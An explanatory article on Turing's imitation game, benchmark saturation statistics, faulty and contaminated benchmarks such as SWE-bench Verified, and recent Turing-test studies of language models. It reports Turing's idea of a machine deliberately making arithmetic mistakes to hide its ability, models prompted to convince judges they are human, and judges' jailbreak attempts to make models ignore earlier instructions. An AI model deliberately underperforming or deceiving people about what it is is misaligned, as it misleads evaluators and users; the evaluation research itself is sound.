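# Benchmark saturation and the declining value of conversational imitation tests

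## What are imitation tests and benchmark saturation?

A machine passes an imitation test if human judges cannot tell it from a person, or mistake it for one. The best-known example is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

Benchmark saturation is a more general problem. Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score close to the top and researchers can no longer use the scores to tell them apart.

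Benchmark saturation is now relevant to imitation tests because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can pass the Turing test. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) showed this in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. To judge whether the test is still useful or has become a formality, we need to know what Turing wanted from it and how tests in general lose their usefulness.

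### Turing's game

Turing began with a game played by three people, with no machine involved. A judge, whom Turing called the interrogator, sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and questions both to work out which is which. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If asked about his hair, for instance, he might say that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought that she would probably do best to tell the truth. She can also insist that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help because the man can say the same. They answer by teleprinter so that the judge can't identify them by voice.

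Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the judge would guess wrong as often as when the game was played between a man and a woman, and he proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?"

On a literal reading, the machine has to pretend to be a woman, and some scholars accept that reading. Graham Oppy and David Dowe, who survey the dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, favor the more common view that the machine pretends to be a human being, against a human opponent of either sex. Turing's text supports this view, because later in his paper he gives the woman's part to a man without comment.

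In the version of the test that Jones and Bergen describe, a judge exchanges typed messages with two witnesses (Turing's term), one human and one machine. Both try to persuade the judge that they are the human, and the judge decides which one is.

Turing meant the questioning to range widely. In the sample exchange in his original paper, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and takes about half a minute to add 34957 to 70764, giving 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing later explains that a machine programmed to play the game well would hide its arithmetical ability by making mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

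### Why Turing replaced the question

Turing thought "Can machines think?" was a poor question to start with because answering it requires definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions had to follow ordinary usage, one would have to find them by opinion poll, which he considered absurd. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, suspects Turing had another reason that he didn't state. Dictionaries around 1950 came close to defining a machine as something that acts without thought, so following ordinary usage would have settled the question against machines in advance.

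The game avoids those words. It also draws what Turing called "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities, so it doesn't penalise a machine for lacking skin or a voice, or a person for being slower than an aeroplane. The judge can bring up almost any subject.

The game rests on an argument about other minds. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it actually felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, none of us could be sure that anyone else thinks. In practice, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". If conversation is good enough evidence that a stranger thinks, Turing saw no principled reason to reject it for a machine.

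Jack Copeland (2004), who edited Turing's writings in *The Essential Turing*, points out that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. On Copeland's reading, success in the imitation game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and so fail. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine did play well. Because a failure proves little, the debate over the test's worth is about what a pass proves.

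Turing may not have wanted anyone to run the test. In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) argues that Turing used it as a thought experiment, changing the players from passage to passage as his argument required. That would explain why he specified so little. Turing did sketch a trial with several judges and statistics on how often they were right, but he set the idea aside because his question was about imaginable computers, and the machines of 1950 could not settle it.

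### One witness or two

The game has three parties: a judge, a person and a machine. Turing also mentioned a two-party version, in which the judge talks to a single witness. He compared it to an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands the material or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He returned to the idea in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). There, a jury instead of a single judge questions a hidden witness, who is sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

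Dropping the second witness changes what a result can show. A trusting judge who calls every witness human gives every machine a perfect score in a two-party test, but in a three-party test the same judge has to call one of the two witnesses a machine. The opposite bias is just as damaging. Diane Proudfoot recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that Turing worried jurors might say "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled.

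Jones and Bergen add that a judge with two witnesses can compare the machine directly with a real person, while a judge with one witness has only a mental picture of how people behave. They conclude that a machine that does well in a two-party test is easy to mistake for a human, while one that judges pick as the human half the time in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human under those conditions.

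Rapaport defends the two-party version by arguing that all the ordinary people the judge has ever talked with serve as an implicit control. This seems right but incomplete, because those remembered people, unlike a human witness, cannot answer the judge's next question.

### The prediction and the pass mark

Turing's paper also contains a forecast that people often confuse with the test. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the game so well that an average judge would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

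A machine that just met Turing's forecast would still lose most of its games. If the judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the machine's win rate, the share of three-party games in which the judge picks it as the human, is 30 per cent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oppy and Dowe distinguish the forecast from the test. An experimenter can adjust the percentage and the time limit, which Turing fixed only to make a definite prediction about the end of the century. The test could still be a good one even if he was badly wrong about the date.

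Turing may not have regarded 70 per cent as a pass. According to Proudfoot, he predicted in 1952 that a machine would need at least another hundred years to pass the unrestricted test. He may have grown more pessimistic in two years, but the two statements are consistent if the 1950 figure was a milestone on the way to passing.

Proudfoot lists three pass marks proposed in the literature. Some writers adopt the numbers in the forecast. Others ask whether judges go wrong as often with the machine as they do in the game between the man and the woman. Copeland favours this reading because it gives the opening game a purpose. The third approach, which matters most for recent work, compares the judges with chance. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges are no better than chance at telling it from a person. With two witnesses, guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, so the machine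 needs a win rate that is not reliably below 50 per cent.

A win rate of 50 per cent is a much stricter standard than 30 per cent, but bored judges who click at random will also produce it. An experimenter therefore has to show that the same judges can identify a weak machine.

Even with the pass mark settled, a report that a machine "passed" means little unless the reader knows how the test was run. Turing did not say how many games a machine should play or whether judges should be paid for being right, though in 1952 he said that they should not be experts on machines. Oppy and Dowe argue that success in the game can be stronger or weaker evidence of intelligence, and that many long games against skilled judges support the claim far better than one short game against novices.

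### How a test loses its value

Imitation tests are unusual in AI research because each judge makes up new questions and compares a machine with a person. A benchmark gives every system the same tasks and typically compares machines with one another. The terms researchers use for benchmarks are still useful for discussing imitation tests, and a school exam can illustrate them.

Suppose a school sets the same arithmetic paper every year, with forty questions and one mark scheme. The paper and its mark scheme together form a *benchmark*. Its *ceiling* is the best score anyone can get in practice, which is forty, or thirty-nine if one answer in the mark scheme is wrong. *Discriminative power* is a test's ability to detect real differences. The paper has it if pupils who can do long division reliably outscore pupils who cannot.

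In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as *saturated* when its top scores are near the ceiling and so close together that the gaps between them could be noise. In the school example, this happens when the ten best pupils all score thirty-eight or thirty-nine, close to full marks, and their order depends on who made a careless mistake.

Akhtar and colleagues use the word *stagnation* for when the top scores bunch together well short of the ceiling. This can happen on a maths test if the best pupils all get stuck at the same score because nobody has taught them fractions. Once somebody does, the test may begin to separate them again. A stagnant benchmark can recover in the same way when a new kind of system arrives. In practice it is often hard to tell which condition a benchmark is in, because good estimates of its noise and its ceiling are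 rare.

These definitions don't depend on human performance. A benchmark can still be useful for comparing two systems that both match people, as long as it measures a difference between them.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. If the arithmetic questions are written in long, tangled sentences, the paper is partly a reading test. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, as the mark out of forty stands in for being good with numbers. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimise for the proxy. For example, teachers who know the forty questions can drill their pupils on them, which raises the marks without making the pupils any better at checking a bill.

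With these terms in hand, one can see that the complaint "this test is no longer any use" covers three different situations.

Every good system may have reached the top of a test's scale. This is called saturation, and it does not count against the test. Akhtar and colleagues remark that if a benchmark was valid, its saturation means the task can be considered solved. The test has lost only its ability to rank the successful systems, which a harder test might restore.

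The score may instead never have measured the intended ability. If so, the test was just as flawed when machines were failing it, but the flaw was easier to overlook because no one had to explain a passing score. Harder questions of the same kind would not fix this flaw.

A test score may also stop tracking the ability it once measured because people began building systems to score well on that test. Older results may still be valid even if newer ones are misleading, so anyone interpreting a high score has to ask how the developers prepared the system.

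These situations can overlap, and high scores look much the same in all of them. Imitation tests add a complication because their ceiling is a win rate of 50 per cent, the rate for a machine that judges cannot tell from a person. Above that rate, judges choose the machine over real people more often than not, and it is not obvious that this makes it a better imitation. The later sections examine which of the three explanations applies to imitation tests: saturation, a score that was never valid, or optimisation that broke the link between score and ability.

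## How does a benchmark stop telling systems apart?

A question that every pupil gets right, or that every pupil gets wrong, doesn't help a teacher rank them. Item response theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s and 1960s for human exams, expresses this as a formula. Researchers now apply it to AI benchmarks to show how fast a question loses its value as systems improve.

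### How much one question reveals

The theory calls each question an *item*. It places the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item on the same scale, so that the chance of a correct answer depends on the distance between them. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models, the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

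P is the probability that the system answers correctly, θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which is how steeply P rises with ability. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50 per cent. With a = 1, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so Hofmann and colleagues estimated the items' difficulty and discrimination by fitting the formula to the right and wrong answers of 102 language models.

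The item's *information* measures how precisely an answer pins down the system's ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up across items, and the uncertainty in the estimated ability is inversely proportional to the square root of the total. An item is most informative when the system has an even chance of getting it right, and its information is then a²/4, where a measures how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones.

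Suppose a = 1. An item that matches the system's ability carries 0.25 units of information. If an item is three units too easy, the system gets it right 95.3 per cent of the time, and the information is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. That is 18 per cent of what the well-matched item carries, so a thousand such items measure the system about as precisely as 180 well-matched ones. At five units too easy, the share falls below 3 per cent.

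Near the top of a scale, scores fluctuate less, but the differences that the test is supposed to detect shrink much faster than the random noise. The noise in a score of 95 per cent is less than half the noise in a score of 50 per cent. One extra unit of ability raises the chance of success from 50 to 73 per cent on the well-matched item, but only from 95.3 to 98.2 per cent on the easy item, a gain about one eighth as large.

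Even a sharp item that separates one generation of systems very well can be nearly useless for the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that doubling a quadruples the information, but the increase is exactly fourfold only when the item matches the system. Three units away from its target, an item with a = 2 carries about 0.01 units of information, less than a quarter of what an item with a = 1 carries at the same distance.

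The formula is symmetrical, so an item three units too hard loses just as much information. No fixed set of questions is therefore best for every system. Hofmann and colleagues illustrated this with HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion, by simulating a model whose ability rose steadily during training. The most informative items were very easy ones at the start and very difficult ones at the end. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) likewise found that many benchmark items carry almost no information about the weakest and the strongest models, although part of that drop in information came from treating the estimated difficulties as exact.

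The number of questions in a benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to its precision. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the vast majority of items on three safety benchmarks gave little information about a middling model, and that a few items that separated models sharply supplied most of the information.

In an imitation test, the curve that relates ability to win rate flattens at 50 per cent instead of 100. Information depends on the slope of that curve, so it still falls towards zero at the top. The noise doesn't fall, because each game near the top is close to a coin toss, which is as noisy as a yes-or-no result can be.

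### Measuring saturation on 60 benchmarks

Calculating item information requires each system's answer to each item. Akhtar and colleagues wanted a measure that needs only public leaderboard scores, so they built one from the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best systems.

They start with the noise in a single score. If a system answers a share s of the items correctly, its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the score, is

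SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff)

The effective size, n_eff, would normally be n, the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues instead use the square root of n, so a test of 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

The standard error of the gap between the top score s₁ and the fifth score s₅ combines the two errors:

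SE_gap = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

The normalised range is the gap divided by this noise, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap. The saturation index, exp(−R²), equals 1 when the top five systems tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

The researchers chose the benchmarks by reviewing 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-based benchmarks with clear scoring rules, sustained use and current leaderboards, and added others to cover neglected types such as multilingual tests. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high saturation index, including 14 with a very high one.

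They then looked for properties associated with saturation. When a regression considered these properties together, the most consistent predictors were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set. Saturation was higher in older benchmarks and lower in larger ones. Multilingual benchmarks were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones, which may be why they at first seemed to last longer. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those that require free-form answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

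The 29 benchmarks no longer separate the leading systems, but some may be far from solved. The index used to count them covers only half of the paper's definition of saturation. It measures how close together the top scores are, but it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top system always counts as having reached it. LiveBench, a benchmark that its makers refresh regularly, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are about 79 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation.

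The finding about test-set size also follows partly from the formula. For the same set of scores, a benchmark with sixteen times as many items has an R twice as large and therefore a lower index. Larger tests detect smaller differences, so the advice to build them is sound, but the regression adds little independent evidence for it.

### How far the result depends on the formula

The index depends heavily on the square root in the effective size. If a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the best system scores 95 per cent and the fifth best 93, then with n_eff = n^0.5 the test counts as having about 32 items. The standard error of the gap is then 6 percentage points, much larger than the two-point gap itself, and the index is 0.89. With the full 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.1 points and the index is 0.03.

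| Effective size | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (n^0) | 33.6 points | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |
| About 32 (n^0.5) | 6.0 points | 0.34 | 0.89 | High |
| 1,000 (full n) | 1.1 points | 1.88 | 0.03 | Low |

The same leaderboard is highly saturated under one setting and barely saturated under another. Akhtar and colleagues ran a similar check on their real data. When they replaced the square root of n with n, the order of the benchmarks changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3 per cent of the benchmarks kept the same label. Even comparing the top three systems instead of the top five changed the label of more than half.

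The study concludes that the ordering of benchmarks is stable and that most changes are between neighbouring labels. This seems fair. The study is good evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but much weaker evidence that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated, because that figure depends on where the cutoffs between labels are set.

The full n is the textbook setting for questions drawn at random. Even that overstates the noise in one respect, because the formula assumes the two systems answered different sets of questions. They answered the same ones, and a question-by-question comparison usually detects smaller differences. However, leaderboard scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the number of questions, such as the wording of the instructions. Some allowance for this makes sense, but there is no particular reason to use the square root.

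The labels also fit poorly with the statistical test in the same paper. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that test cannot distinguish the top systems when R is at most 1.96, which corresponds to an index above about 0.02. So even in the example with an index of 0.03, labelled "low", the top systems are indistinguishable by this test. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five systems missed between four and nine problems each. The published index is 0.92. Using the full n would cut it to about 0.14, but R would still be only 1.4. The standard test with the full n is more useful here because it shows that five extra mistakes in 500 are not enough to establish a difference.

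### Do private test sets help?

Keeping a test's questions private stops developers from training on them, but Akhtar and colleagues found similar saturation in public and private benchmarks. In the slides for their conference talk, they write that private test sets have "no protective effect" once the general character of the questions is known.

The data cannot support a claim that strong, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. Even if private test sets halved the risk of saturation, a sample this small would probably not reveal the difference.

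The evidence on age is weaker than the summary suggests, too. Highly saturated benchmarks made up 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old and 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Age was a stronger predictor in the joint regression. Akhtar and colleagues interpret it as a sign of exposure, with developers optimising against the same benchmark until their systems converge, though they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify the cause. A simpler explanation is that the older benchmarks were designed to challenge weaker systems, in which case scores would have bunched at the top even if nobody had optimised for them.

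Still, there is good reason to doubt that secrecy prevents saturation, since pupils who learn long division will get full marks on a hidden paper as well as a published one. Secrecy instead helps ensure that a high score reflects ability. A private benchmark and a public one might reach 95 per cent in the same month and have the same saturation index, the first because the systems improved and the second because they had seen the answers.

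### Wrong answers in the answer key

Even a perfect system will score below 100 per cent if the benchmark's answer key contains errors. Suppose 5 of 100 questions have a wrong official answer, and a model is marked wrong on all five. Those questions account for a sixth of its apparent mistakes if it scores 70, but five-sixths if it scores 94. An error rate that was harmless when systems were weak therefore ends up dominating the comparison between strong ones.

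Error rates of this size are common. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) collects several estimates, including an average of at least 3.3 per cent across ten widely used test sets. Experts rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and put the error rate at 6.49 per cent overall and 57 per cent in one subject. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 models on 10,980 images. For the five most accurate models, 42 to 48 per cent of the errors were on images flagged as mislabelled.

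The mistakes also spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that faulty answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in a harder version of MMLU reappeared in later benchmarks built from them, by which time people were treating the original answers as settled. Other items had no single best answer. In item response theory, a wrong answer key lowers an item's discrimination, because more able systems are no longer more likely to give the "correct" answer. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the low-discrimination items in their data were mislabelled.

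Programming benchmarks usually use automated tests instead of an answer key, and errors in the tests can be harder to spot. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a real software problem and the code from before the repair, then writes a fix. Tests the model can't see determine whether the fix passes.

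OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, the company stopped reporting scores on it, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress.

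OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Some tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Other tests were too broad. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check whether two other faults, which the original programmers fixed at the same time, have been repaired.

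The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of these by legitimate means, the real ceiling would be about 84 per cent, only three points above the best score at the time. The research group Epoch AI, in its own review of the benchmark, called the error rate "relatively low". The two assessments are compatible, because a benchmark can be mostly sound and still have faults in a large share of the tasks that the best systems have yet to solve.

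### When systems have seen the answers

A ceiling below 100 per cent provides a check on cheating, deliberate or not. A pupil who gives the same wrong answer as a misprinted answer key has probably seen the key. OpenAI noticed something similar when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the software had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1.

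*Contamination* occurs when test questions or their answers get into the data used to train a model. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its problems and their official fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. To see how widespread the exposure was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

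These experiments show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores, since a model might remember a fix that it could have written anyway. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes work by Liang and colleagues that helps with this question. When asked to name the files involved in a problem, models were right up to 76 per cent of the time on SWE-bench projects and up to 53 per cent on other projects. The difference suggests that the models were familiar with the SWE-bench projects, although the projects may also have differed in difficulty.

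*BenchChecker* (2026) tried to measure how contamination affects scores by removing tasks that it identified as contaminated. The success rates of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8 per cent of their previous value. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, the fall exceeded 20 per cent for all ten, compared with less than 10 per cent on shorter tasks. If that pattern is right, contamination inflates scores most on the hard tasks that are supposed to separate the best systems.

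Memorising an answer raises P in the formula from the start of this section but leaves θ unchanged. Contamination can therefore make systems' scores converge near the maximum, or create a false gap between a system that has seen more of the test and one that has seen less. OpenAI concluded that rising scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it called for privately written tests, a safeguard that Akhtar and colleagues consider ineffective. Since contamination and saturation are different problems, keeping tests private could be worthwhile even if it doesn't delay saturation.

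In the meantime, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. An audit reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) had estimated that about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the best score on the public portion of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

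If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task and none of the others would score 70. The leading system scored 80.3, so it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have memorised the fixes or guessed the hidden requirements, or some of the tests may have been too lenient. Outsiders can't easily find out because, as Ganhotra complains, OpenAI did not publish its findings task by task.

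### Mastery and lost resolution

When scores cluster near the maximum, the systems may have mastered the task, or the benchmark may no longer be able to measure the differences between them. Akhtar and colleagues consider only the second a defect. Developers have often assumed that the systems had mastered the task and blamed the few remaining mistakes on bad questions.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested that assumption by cleaning up samples from 15 older benchmarks. They ran several leading models on the questions and inspected by hand each one that at least one model was marked wrong on. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. One discarded problem mentions ten cattle stalls and then refers to "the twenty stalls". The method misses any bad question on which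 all the models agree with the key, so it gives a minimum count of the faults.

The suspicion about faulty questions was largely justified. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from such questions. In GSM8K, where leading models scored about 95 per cent, the rate of faulty questions was higher than the models' reported error rate.

But models still made real mistakes after the cleaning. On most of the corrected benchmarks, no model available in January 2025 got everything right. Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". When asked what "it" refers to, they chose the pen instead of the coffee. Newer models may well answer correctly, but the older ones already scored high enough that developers were retiring such tests as solved.

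Whether a small difference between high scores matters depends on what the scores are for. The gap between 95 and 99 per cent may be too small to matter when deciding which of two systems is better at school mathematics, but someone who relies on a system to process a thousand invoices would get 50 mistakes at 95 per cent accuracy and 10 at 99. Vendrow and colleagues argue that researchers usually neglect this second use. Researchers introduce a test when models score below 50 per cent, lose interest when scores level off at 90 to 95, and move on to something harder, so developers have little incentive to eliminate the remaining errors.

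Those errors can also be systematic. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85 per cent of the time. On a broad benchmark with only a few such questions, an error that consistent would lower a model's score by a fraction of a point, less than mistakes in the answer key would.

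## Have language models passed the imitation test?

Each judge in an imitation test makes up the questions, so there is no answer key to leak or misprint. But the results depend on who the judges are, how long they have and what instructions the machine gets. Researchers testing OpenAI's models under different conditions have found that judges identify the machine between 23 and 97 per cent of the time.

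The strongest evidence that language models can pass comes from a three-party experiment by Jones and Bergen, published as a preprint in March 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The results of several earlier tests were hard to interpret.

### Earlier tests

In 2023 the company AI21 Labs put a game online in which players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 1.5 million people played in the first month. Players guessed right in 73 per cent of games with a person and 60 per cent of games with a bot, so the bots passed as human in 40 per cent of their games.

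That 40 per cent is hard to interpret. Each side usually sent only four or five messages of at most 100 characters. Both players were guessing at once, and some people pretended to be bots for fun, so players often mistook a real bot's nonsense for a person pretending. The game also had no deliberately weak bot to check whether players were paying attention.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran five-minute games on a public website, with separate roles for judge and witness. As a weak baseline they used ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches patterns in what the user types and replies from a script. Judges thought ELIZA was human in 22 per cent of its games, and thought real people were human in 66 per cent of theirs. For GPT-4, the rate ranged from 6 to 49.7 per cent, depending on the instructions it received.

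In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used a slightly updated version of the best of those instructions in a more controlled two-party test. They recruited 500 people, each of whom played once. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games, the older GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent, ELIZA in 22 per cent and real people in 67 per cent.

Judges called GPT-4 human at a rate statistically indistinguishable from 50 per cent, so Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass. But the judges called people human significantly more often, which means they could still tell the two apart to some extent. With equal numbers of human and GPT-4 witnesses, judges answering at these rates would have been right 56.5 per cent of the time. The published version of the paper (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) added a test on undergraduates in which that gap disappeared.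 Judges called the newer GPT-4o human in 77 per cent of games and real people human in 71 per cent.

Machines did much worse when judges could compare them directly with a person. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) describe a three-party test by Restrepo Echavarría in which the judge identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. They then ran their own test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with GPT-4-Turbo and no time limit. Judges typically took about 12 minutes and identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

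### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen preregistered their experiment, putting their hypotheses on public record in advance. Their main hypothesis was that judges would do no better than chance against models with a persona prompt, which told the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

The experiment had two groups of participants, first 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and then 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges did not learn after each game whether they had been right.

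The analysis covers 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, so a judge saw about four replies from each witness.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters), and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and Llama played both with and without the persona prompt. The plainer prompt included the rules of the game, recent news, and instructions explaining that the model was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. Every machine's messages arrived after a short delay because an instant reply would have revealed that it was a machine.

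| System | Persona prompt | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific workers | Win rate, overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | n/a | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the human witness significantly more often than chance in both groups. This result is much more secure than a score near 50 per cent, which can mean only that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

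The evidence for Llama is weaker. It won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates, which Jones and Bergen count as a pass because the rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. But with so few games, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 55 per cent, so the students may have had a modest ability to spot it. The results for the models without a persona in the Prolific group are also uncertain. Their win rates of 47 and 42 per cent were not significantly below chance, but each is based on fewer than 80 games, and the undergraduates caught both models easily.

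ELIZA's results show that the judges could detect a weak machine, but in almost a quarter of games they judged the 1960s chatbot, rather than the real person, to be the human. Some of these judges may have been careless, but others had reasons. One wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude", which is a reasonable assumption about ChatGPT but not about ELIZA.

Careless judging can't explain GPT-4.5's success, because random guessing pulls a win rate towards 50 per cent but never past it. If every attentive judge spotted ELIZA, and its wins all came from judges tossing a coin, then its 23 per cent win rate implies that 46 per cent of verdicts were coin tosses. The same rate of guessing would account for 23 points of GPT-4.5's 73 per cent. The other 50 points must come from the remaining 54 per cent of verdicts, so more than nine in ten attentive judges chose GPT-4.5. Assuming a higher rate of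 guessing would make that proportion higher still.

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, because ELIZA also runs on instructions written by a person, and a language model with no prompt would fail trivially by saying it is an AI. Their reply is fair, but the result still means that GPT-4.5 passed by playing a character the researchers had chosen, and did not produce an equally convincing imitation when told only to seem human.

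### What the judges asked

The judges in Jones and Bergen's study mostly made conversation, whereas Turing's imagined judge asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Jones and Bergen classified the questions in each game, allowing more than one category per game. Judges made small talk about jobs and daily life in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

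Judges were most often right when they did something odd, such as typing nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore all earlier ones. Few judges tried either. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least successful approaches. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love, and can draw on these when they answer.

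These are correlations, and the judges who thought of trying a jailbreak may have been better judges anyway. Comparing the two groups gives some support to this. The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific workers did, but they were also more accurate with nearly every other kind of question. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as current slang and where to get lunch on campus. Even so, most of them judged GPT-4.5 with a persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human.

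Successful questioning strategies also seem to go out of date. Asking about human experiences was one of the better strategies in both earlier two-party studies, and judges who used it in the 2024 test were right 75 per cent of the time. In the later three-party experiment, it was one of the worst, though the comparison is loose because the formats differ.

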